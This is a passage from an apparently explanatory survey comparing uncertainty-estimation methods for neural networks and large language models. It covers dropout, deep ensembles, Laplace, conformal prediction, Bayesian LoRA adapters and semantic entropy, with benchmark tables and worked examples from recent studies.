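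Dropout needs less training than an ensemble but often more computation per prediction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that imitate slow engineering simulations, used 20 dropout passes and five ensemble members. Dropout therefore took a fifth of the training and storage but four times as many passes per prediction. Using fewer passes saves time but makes the uncertainty estimate noisier. A standard deviation calculated from 50 Gaussian draws is typically off by about 10%, one from 20 draws by 16%, and one from five draws by a third.

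Last-layer Laplace adds very little computation. With n training examples and d features, building the covariance matrix takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *CLAPS*). For 50,000 examples and 512 features, that is about 13 billion operations, far less than one epoch of training a ResNet-18.

Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026), in *SCOPE Before You Sample*, timed several methods on six small regression datasets. Their method, SCOPE, runs MCMC only in the few directions of weight space that most affect the edge of the prediction region, and uses variational inference for the rest. The times exclude the methods' shared initial training. The last two columns show how much higher each method's negative log-likelihood was than HMC's on the six datasets and two simulations.

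| Method | Median time | Median gap to HMC | Worst gap to HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 71 s | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| SCOPE | 89 s | 0.002 | 0.266 |
| Variational inference | 94 s | 0.176 | 0.585 |
| HMC | 1,171 s | 0 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,634 s | 0.032 | 1.294 |

At the median, Laplace took less than a twentieth of the ensemble's time, and its likelihood was only slightly worse. But both methods did badly in their worst cases. A gap of 1.294 means that the ensemble assigned the true outcomes, on geometric average, less than a third of the probability density that HMC did. HMC's running time was competitive only because the networks were small.

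### Two bad results for ensembles

Deep ensembles became the standard for shifted data after a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and others, the first large comparison of its kind. According to *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ensembles consistently did better than the other methods in that study as the shift grew. Results for ensembles look much worse in two engineering studies from 2026.

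Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, trained a neural operator with 33.7 million weights to predict the temperature at every point of a 32 × 32 grid over a computer chip. A neural operator maps one whole field, such as heat sources, to another, such as temperatures, instead of solving the physical equation each time. Chin used 800 simulations for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The dropout and ensemble bands extended two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and the target was 90% coverage.

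| Method | Coverage | Average width | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 50 passes | 77.2% | 0.021 | 105 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 52.4% | 0.013 | 10.5 ms |
| Conformal, constant width | 88.9% | 0.019 | 2.1 ms |
| Conformal, scaled by dropout | 89.1% | 0.019 | 107 ms |

The simplest conformal method was the fastest and came close to the target. Its intervals were narrower on average than dropout's but covered more of the true values, so dropout's bands must have been too narrow in some places and wider than necessary in others. The last row is puzzling because multiplying every dropout band by the same number can't make the bands narrower on average and also raise their coverage from 77% to 89%. Chin adds a small constant to the dropout spread before scaling, and perhaps that accounts for most of the difference. The study reports these results for only one type of chip.

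Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared dropout with an ensemble on simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam. The simulations varied two steel thicknesses, with 85 for training and five for testing. Chavare checked whether bands of two standard deviations contained the displacement of one point on the beam at 101 moments during the crash.

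Dropout with learned rates covered 100% of these moments with bands averaging 13.8 mm wide, while an ensemble of ten covered 42% with bands averaging 7.7 mm. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate (an error of 2.9%, compared with 4.5% for dropout), but it needed ten training runs instead of one.

In two of the five test crashes, the ensemble members agreed closely and were all wrong in the same direction, so coverage was only 5% and 6%. Coverage reached 65% to 67% in the other three, but largely because one member had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the band, so the ensemble was not reliable. The result for dropout is weak evidence too, because the 101 moments in each crash lie on one smooth curve, which gives the study closer to five independent observations than 505. Dropout's band widths also had a rank correlation of only 0.2 with the errors across the five crashes.

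### What the bands leave out

Neither study used the full ensemble recipe, in which each member also predicts a noise variance, so their uncertainty bands show only the disagreement between members. The simulators add no noise, so the bands omit no measurement noise, but they leave out any error that all members share. A variance output could have learned some of that shared error from the training data.

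The small number of members explains part of the shortfall. If the truth were one more draw from the same Gaussian as the members' predictions, two standard deviations would cover about 86% of outcomes with five members and 91% with ten, instead of the usual 95%. Most of the drop from 95% to 52% and 42% is still unexplained.

Adding a variance output does not always help. Zhan and colleagues tested methods on artificial data with real noise, using networks that all had a variance output. Their ensembles covered only 56% to 60% of outcomes, against a target of 90%, at every training set size from 30 to 500 examples. A single network never covered more than 5%, because it fitted the training outcomes so closely that its predicted variance collapsed, much as quantile outputs do when a network overfits. *Ribbon* (2026) makes comparisons fairer by estimating one noise variance after training and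 adding it to every method.

### How far does a ranking carry over?

Zhan and colleagues tested six methods on five regression datasets: the artificial one, building energy use, concrete strength, the motion of a robot arm (Kin8nm) and yacht hull resistance. For each training set size, they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method on each. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the predicted distribution and the outcome; lower is better. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the scores. The table gives the probability that dropout's average score is better than the ensemble's.

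| Training examples | Artificial | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

Someone who tested only on the energy data would be certain that dropout is better than ensembles after using 50 examples, but almost certain of the opposite after using 200. Ensembles do better on the yacht data at every size.

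A probability of 1.00 also doesn't mean the difference is large. On the artificial data with 50 examples, the average scores were 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble. In a new experiment with a single training set, dropout would beat the ensemble only about 72% of the time. Most published comparisons are closer to that single experiment than to an average over 50 experiments.

Which method looks better also depends on the score. With 500 artificial examples, the ensemble had a better CRPS than conformal prediction (0.170 compared with 0.185), but it covered 56% of outcomes, compared with 87% for conformal prediction. Some methods also failed to run properly. With 30 artificial examples, SWAG failed to converge in 42% of attempts, and Zhan and colleagues left those runs out of SWAG's scores.

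Conformal prediction failed on the concrete data, where its coverage fell from 93% with 30 training examples to 59% with 500. The coverage theorem rules out such a low average for exchangeable data, so either the test data differed from the calibration data or the implementation contained a mistake. Zhan and colleagues do not explain the fall. For the artificial data, they used the last 30% of the examples as the test set. If they did the same with the concrete data, and its rows are not in random order, the calibration examples would not represent the test examples. This explanation fits the fall in coverage, because more training data would make the network better at predicting the calibration examples but not the test examples.

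These networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained on at most 500 examples, so the results don't refute the advantage of ensembles on large image datasets. But they show that the ranking of methods on one small dataset is poor evidence of their ranking on another.

### Combining two methods

A combined method uses a network, an ensemble or dropout to determine which inputs get wider intervals, then uses conformal calibration to set the intervals' overall width.

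*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (Nava, Johny and colleagues, 2026) combined conformal prediction with dropout. Each prediction interval lay between two quantiles of the dropout predictions, chosen to reach 80% coverage on 188 calibration examples. Across five datasets, calibration raised coverage from 45–68% to 77–81%.

However, the calibrated intervals were wider than those of conformalised quantile regression on all five datasets. Their main advantage is that a user can change the target coverage without retraining. But the intervals can never extend beyond the most extreme dropout predictions, so if outcomes often fall outside that range, no choice of quantiles reaches the target coverage. Dividing the errors by the dropout spread, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

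Kim and colleagues used last-layer Laplace to supply the shape. Their method, CLAPS, gives each input the variance

v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where h²(x) is the noise variance that the network predicts, φ(x) is the list of features, and Σ is the covariance of the last layer's weights. Noisy training examples count for less in Σ. The conformal score is the error divided by the square root of v(x).

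On eight real datasets, CLAPS kept coverage at about 90% and made intervals 1.3% narrower on average than the same network without the Laplace term. Constant-width intervals were 16.8% wider than that simpler version's, so nearly all the benefit of varying the width came from the predicted noise. The Laplace term helped slightly more on the fifth of test inputs farthest from the training data, where it raised coverage by half a percentage point and left the width almost unchanged.

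The same experiment gives another example of an unstable ranking. Conformalised quantile regression produced intervals 40% wider than those scaled by the predicted noise, but in the original experiments of Romano and colleagues its intervals were the narrowest of all the conformal methods.

CLEAR, which scales the aleatoric and epistemic widths separately, reported larger gains. After Azizi and colleagues applied a conformal correction to deep ensembles and simultaneous quantile regression, CLEAR's intervals were still 27.9% and 13.2% narrower, respectively, so poor calibration of those methods does not fully explain its advantage in the earlier comparison. Quantile regression on the errors of a central prediction nearly matched CLEAR on width, but its pinball loss was 9.4% higher, so CLEAR placed its intervals better than the widths alone suggest.

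Combined methods can lose the conformal guarantee if they use the calibration data twice. CLEAR's main experiments used the same examples to choose the ratio between the two widths and to set the level. The finite-sample guarantee applies only to a modified version. SCOPE also reuses its calibration data by default, but offers a version with a separate calibration set for users who need the guarantee. Reuse changed coverage by at most 2.3 percentage points on SCOPE's eight main benchmarks, and by at most 2.9 in a separate test with calibration sets of different sizes. Azizi and colleagues warn that small calibration sets could lead to overfitting; all of theirs had at least 150 examples.

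### Matching the method to the task

Someone who needs a guaranteed error rate should use split conformal prediction, with a few hundred examples reserved for calibration. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. The evidence does not show whether quantile outputs or a predicted noise variance gives better-shaped intervals, so it is sensible to compare both on part of the training data before calibrating the better one.

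Choosing cases for a person to review is different because it depends only on how the cases rank by uncertainty. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) predicted how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins and tested on molecules with unfamiliar chemical frameworks. Their network contained several sub-networks, called experts, and they used the experts' disagreement as one measure of uncertainty. They scored each ranking by removing the most uncertain predictions first and measuring how quickly the average error fell. A perfect score of zero means the error fell as quickly as it would have if they had removed the largest errors first.

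| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16% | 0.59 |
| Expert disagreement | 48% | 0.58 |
| Expert disagreement, calibrated | 91% | 0.58 |
| Conformal, constant width | 91% | 0.80 |

Dropout had very poor coverage but ranked the predictions almost as well as the best method. Constant-width intervals couldn't rank them at all, since every molecule gets the same width. Calibrating the expert disagreement multiplied every width by the same number, which fixed its coverage without changing the ranking. The calibrated intervals could therefore still rank predictions, but they were 20% wider on average than the constant-width ones.

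None of these methods reliably detects unfamiliar inputs. In two-dimensional experiments by Grefsrud and colleagues, two kinds of ensemble, dropout and evidential deep learning (in which one network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities) did not become more uncertain far from the data. A Gaussian process did, as did a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the distribution of the inputs in each class. On images, deep ensembles usually do better than a single network, but a purpose-built detector can do better still. The only useful test is to collect the kinds of input the system might receive by accident and check whether their uncertainty scores are higher than those of familiar inputs.

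Someone choosing which examples to label should look only at epistemic uncertainty, as Azizi and colleagues point out. Suppose input A has a noise variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 1, while input B has 1 and 4. In a last-layer Laplace model, one new label at an input reduces its epistemic variance v by v²/(v + noise variance), which is 0.1 for A and 3.2 for B. B is therefore a much better choice, even though A has the larger total variance (10 compared with 5). Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can also guide the choice, but part of it comes from the random starting weights and may not shrink when the new labels arrive. Badkul and Xie suggest choosing molecules by the width of their intervals, but they have not tested this.

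A neural network may not be necessary when there are few inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends a plain Gaussian process for smooth problems with up to 10 or 20 inputs and a compute-intensive simulator, and ensembles or dropout when there are too many inputs for a Gaussian process. The crash study, with two thicknesses as inputs and 90 simulations, seems close to the first case.

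If computation is limited and the network must be kept, the reliable option that needs the least computation is a single network with a conformal step, which takes one pass per prediction. Last-layer Laplace adds an epistemic term with little extra computation. Dropout suits users who can train only once but can wait for their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg also list Masksembles, which replaces dropout's random masks with a small fixed set and lets users choose a balance between dropout's lower computation and an ensemble's greater variety. A full ensemble makes most sense when better accuracy alone would justify training several networks, because the uncertainty estimate then requires no extra computation, though it still needs calibration.

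## Can these methods be used on large language models?

Researchers have adapted most of these methods to large language models, but they usually apply them to a small set of added weights and test them on multiple-choice questions. Free-form text needs other methods, most of which compare several answers from one model.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a softmax probability for every possible next token. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five takes 70. Many users can't train or store such a model because they reach it through an interface that returns only text. Written answers also don't come from a fixed list of classes. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability can be spread over many wordings even when nearly all of it is on one answer.

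### Making only the adapters uncertain

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model on a new task. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, B can be 4,096 × 8 and A can be 8 × 4,096. The correction, called an adapter, then has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Bayesian methods can treat the adapter weights as uncertain and all other weights as fixed.

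In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning is also where uncertainty estimates are most needed. Large pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a small dataset makes them overconfident. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 640 questions from Winogrande, which asks which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. The model got 67.4% of the test questions right, with a calibration error of 31.2 percentage points. Its negative log-likelihood was 3.15, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each name a 50% probability every time.

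A Laplace approximation over the roughly 6 million adapter weights cut the calibration error to 2.1 points and the negative log-likelihood to 0.60, with almost the same accuracy. But a model that assigned 67% confidence to its answer on every question would have had a negative log-likelihood of about 0.63, so most of the gain came from removing overconfidence rather than from separating easy questions from hard ones. The approximation added 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. Applying it only to the output layer's adapter left a calibration error of 22.8 points.

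Variational methods learn the spread of the adapter weights during fine-tuning. One of them, BLoB, gives every weight in A its own mean and standard deviation. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce the number of uncertain quantities much further. Their method, ScalaBL, uses

W = W₀ + B · diag(s) · A

where s is a list of eight numbers that scale the eight columns of B. Only s is random, so each adapted matrix needs just 16 extra numbers: eight means and eight standard deviations. With 57 adapted matrices in a 7-billion-weight model, that makes 912.

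The table compares these methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The calibration errors are in percentage points and are for Winogrande with 640 training questions.

| Method | Trained numbers, 7B model | Calibration error, 7B | Trained numbers, 32B model | Calibration error, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of adapters | 3.768 million | 20.1 | 9.646 million | 12.9 |
| Three sets of adapters | 11.305 million | 19.1 | 28.938 million | 11.2 |
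| BLoB | 5.403 million | 7.9 | 14.930 million | 7.5 |
| ScalaBL | 3.769 million | 8.9 | 9.648 million | 10.9 |

ScalaBL nearly matched BLoB on the smaller model but helped much less on the larger one. Laplace could not run on the larger model because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' processor. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports another variant for models of 7 to 30 billion weights. The variant adds about 420,000 parameters, takes about 1.2 times as much computation to train as ordinary LoRA, and reduces calibration error by up to 84%.

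### What do ensembles of adapters add?

An ensemble of adapters needs only one copy of the base model. Five sets of adapters for the 7-billion-weight model would add about 19 million weights, or 0.3%. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) found that such ensembles consistently improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) interprets the ensemble as an approximate posterior and uses disagreement among its members to study how hard different question sets are for Mistral-7B.

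Other researchers have measured smaller gains. In the Llama 2 experiment, an ensemble of three sets of adapters reduced the calibration error only from 31.2 to 24.7 points, probably because all the members fit the same few hundred examples too closely, so averaging them leaves much of their shared overconfidence. Ensembles did better on the 32-billion-weight model, where they were often the best method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, three sets of adapters had a negative log-likelihood of 0.30, compared with 0.49 for one set, 0.32 for ScalaBL and 0.40 for BLoB.

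Sharing the base model saves memory but not computation. Each member changes the activations inside the network, so every question has to pass through the whole model once per member.

### Are they better than plain token probabilities?

For a multiple-choice question, the simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability the model gives to each answer letter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimate with temperature scaling and several Bayesian methods on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. The next table gives calibration errors for the 8-billion-weight model. The ensemble had ten sets of adapters. Dropout, BLoB and ScalaBL each used ten passes.

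| Method | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, 160 training questions | Winogrande, 10,234 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probabilities | 7.9 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9 | 26.1 | 5.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Laplace | 42.9 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 3.0 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

When training data were scarce, the variational methods were much better calibrated than plain probabilities, but temperature scaling did about as well and needs only one pass. With 10,234 training questions the differences were small, and ScalaBL had low calibration error but was less accurate than plain fine-tuning (82.5% compared with 85.9%). Dropout gave almost no benefit with either amount of training data.

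Laplace was severely underconfident on ARC-Challenge, whereas the usual problem is overconfidence. Its calibration error was 42.9 points, and overconfidence could account for at most about 12 of them because the model answered 87.9% of the questions correctly.

The Winogrande comparison gives temperature scaling an unfair advantage, because its temperature was chosen using 30,164 labelled questions that would normally be used for training. Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test by holding out part of the training set for validation. On the small Winogrande set, temperature scaling then had a calibration error of 12.8 points, compared with 7.8 for Laplace. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better, with 4.6 points to Laplace's 7.5.

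ARC-Challenge is also a weak test because the Qwen3 model learned little from the training questions. It scored 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after, so a Bayesian method could do little more than recalibrate it. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage on a task about matching graphs to equations, where the researchers used uncertainty to choose which examples to label, ten at a time. On this task, all of them except Laplace had better likelihoods than the non-Bayesian methods.

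### Sampling part of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) went beyond multiple-choice questions in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, fine-tuning the last attention layer of Llama 3 on science textbooks. They sampled 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights, far more than an adapter has. They ran ten chains of a small-batch version of HMC in parallel and kept the final state of each. The ten copies of the layer hold 2.2 billion weights, compared with 80 billion for ten full models.

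The test used 100 scientific statements in English with the last word missing, and the same statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates the Samoan statements from the English ones. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the missing English word.

| Model | Uncertainty used | AUROC | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|
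| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned model | total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten parallel chains | total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten parallel chains | epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| One long chain | epistemic | 0.17 | 4.28 |

The ten chains raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95, and their total uncertainty alone gave two thirds of that gain. Their loss on English was higher, meaning that they gave the missing word about 18% less probability, on geometric average, than the single fine-tuned model. Chance may explain part of this difference, since the single model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 across four training runs.

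The single long chain failed badly, with an AUROC of 0.17, which means its epistemic uncertainty was usually lower for Samoan than for English. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed in one mode, so its samples agreed even on text they all predicted badly.

The experiment did not include an ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned layers for comparison. This matters because the parallel sampler differs from such an ensemble only by some added noise, which Duffield and colleagues say becomes very small for large datasets. Samoan is also an easy case because a simple language detector would separate it from English, whereas most users want to know which fluent English answers are false.

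### Counting meanings instead of words

Token probabilities are hard to combine into a score for a whole sentence. Multiplying them gives longer sentences lower scores. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a joint probability of only 0.12. Averaging them can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the date has 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

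Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, avoids both problems. The model answers the same question several times, sampling tokens at random. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The uncertainty is the entropy of the probability distribution over these groups.

For example, suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two questions about when a bridge opened.

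| Number of answers | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "1932" | "1890" |
| 3 | "In 1932" | "1905" |
| 2 | "1923" | "1897" |
| 1 | "It opened in 1932" | "1911" |

The entropy of the wordings is 1.85 bits for both questions. When the answers are grouped by meaning, the first question has two different answers with shares of 80% and 20%, so its semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. The second question still has four different answers, so its semantic entropy is 1.85 bits.

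Semantic entropy can still mislead. It is zero if the model gives the same wrong date ten times, and it can be high when a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a river in France". The grouping can also fail. "March 1932" implies "1932" but not the reverse, so the strict rule puts them in separate groups. Ten samples can also miss a rare answer, since an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of never appearing.

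Most of the computation in measuring semantic entropy goes into generating several answers to each question and comparing them. A semantic entropy probe avoids most of this work. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the entropy would be high, and it is trained once on questions whose semantic entropy is already known. The probe needs only one pass through the model, but it requires access to the activations and inherits the errors of semantic entropy.

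A user who sees only text can also ask the model how confident it is. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such stated confidence as easy to obtain but fragile. Its calibration varies widely with the wording of the request and gets worse on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading prompts. With extra training, models can also learn to predict whether their own answers are correct. Either kind of confidence estimate needs to be checked on questions with known answers. If 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, a user can read "90%" as 70%, but only for similar questions.

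Gillis and Trappenberg point out that researchers justify semantic entropy and stated confidence mainly by showing that these measures correlate with errors. Neither measure has a guarantee that would still hold if the model, prompt or subject changed.

### Conformal prediction for text

The prediction sets used for classifiers apply directly to multiple-choice questions, because the answer letters are a fixed list of classes. If the interface hides the probabilities, the user can ask the same question repeatedly and instead use the share of times the model picks each letter.

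For free-form answers, the set can consist of several generated texts, with the aim that at least one is acceptable. One simple way to calibrate it is to take 99 questions and count how many answers the model must generate for each to get an acceptable one. If the 90th smallest count is six, generating six answers to a new question gives at least a 90% chance that one of them is acceptable.

Unlike a classifier, a language model can't always reach its target by making the set larger. If the model never produces an acceptable answer to ten or more of the 99 questions, the 90th smallest count does not exist. The user then has to accept a lower target or let the system abstain. Somebody also has to judge which calibration answers are acceptable, and the guarantee holds only by that judge's standard.

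Long answers often mix true and false statements, so another approach removes the doubtful ones.

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and have a person mark the false ones.
2. Give each claim a confidence, such as the share of other sampled answers that support it.
3. Score each answer by the highest confidence among its false claims, or zero if it has none.
4. Take the 90th smallest of 99 scores as the threshold, and delete every claim in a new answer whose confidence is no higher.

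If the threshold is 0.7 and a new answer has claims with confidences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the procedure deletes only the third. At least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claims. The procedure may also delete many true claims, and an empty answer counts as a success. If ten of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 1.0, the procedure deletes every claim in every new answer.

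All three procedures require the new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which is hard to achieve for a chatbot. Exam questions don't represent what customers ask. Prompts within one conversation depend on one another, and people who dislike an answer often rephrase the question, so difficult questions make up a larger share of actual prompts than of a list of unique questions. A change to the model or its standing instructions also alters the scores, so calibration has to be repeated, but a company that rents access to a model may not know when this happens. Gillis and Trappenberg mention a variant that calibrates each prompt on its nearest neighbours, which relaxes the exchangeability assumption.

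### Is uncertainty about the weights useful for open-ended text?

The argument for using several models is that disagreement between them can distinguish ignorance from a free choice of words, which a single model's entropy can't do. If two sets of adapters each give "big" and "large" a probability of one half, their predictions are the same, and the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is zero. If one set gives "1932" a probability of one and the other gives "1923" a probability of one, all the uncertainty is epistemic. The Llama 3 result fits this argument, since epistemic uncertainty identified unfamiliar text better than total uncertainty did.

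Sommer and Rügamer regard adapters as a suitable size for sampling, and cite the Llama 3 experiment as evidence that sampling can beat strong alternatives, although the experiment's only fine-tuned baseline was a single model. Uncertainty about weights can also help a model retain what it learned earlier in training. When Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another, ordinary training made it worse at predicting the earlier books. Using a Laplace approximation as the prior for the next book largely prevented this by discouraging changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier ones.

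The argument against adapter ensembles is that they capture only a small share of the errors a model may contain. The adapters make up about 0.05% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model, and all the ensemble members share the rest. If the base model learned a false date in pretraining, every member may repeat it. The problem may be worse in larger models. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Kirsch's finding that supposedly independent ensemble members disagree less as networks grow.

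Disagreement over tokens, like ordinary entropy, also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. If one set of adapters always writes "big" and the other always writes "large", the mutual information is 1 bit even though the words mean the same thing. One remedy would be to sample answers from each set, group them by meaning and calculate the mutual information over the groups. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it an open question whether free-form text allows a principled split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at all.

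The adapter experiments scored only multiple-choice answers, so they can't show whether using several sets of adapters helps on open-ended questions. Samplawski and colleagues list this as a limitation of ScalaBL and of the earlier Laplace and BLoB studies. A fair test on open-ended questions would compare methods using the same amount of computation. For example, it could compare ten answers from ten sets of adapters with ten answers from one set, which take about the same number of passes through the model. Semantic entropy can be computed with just one set.
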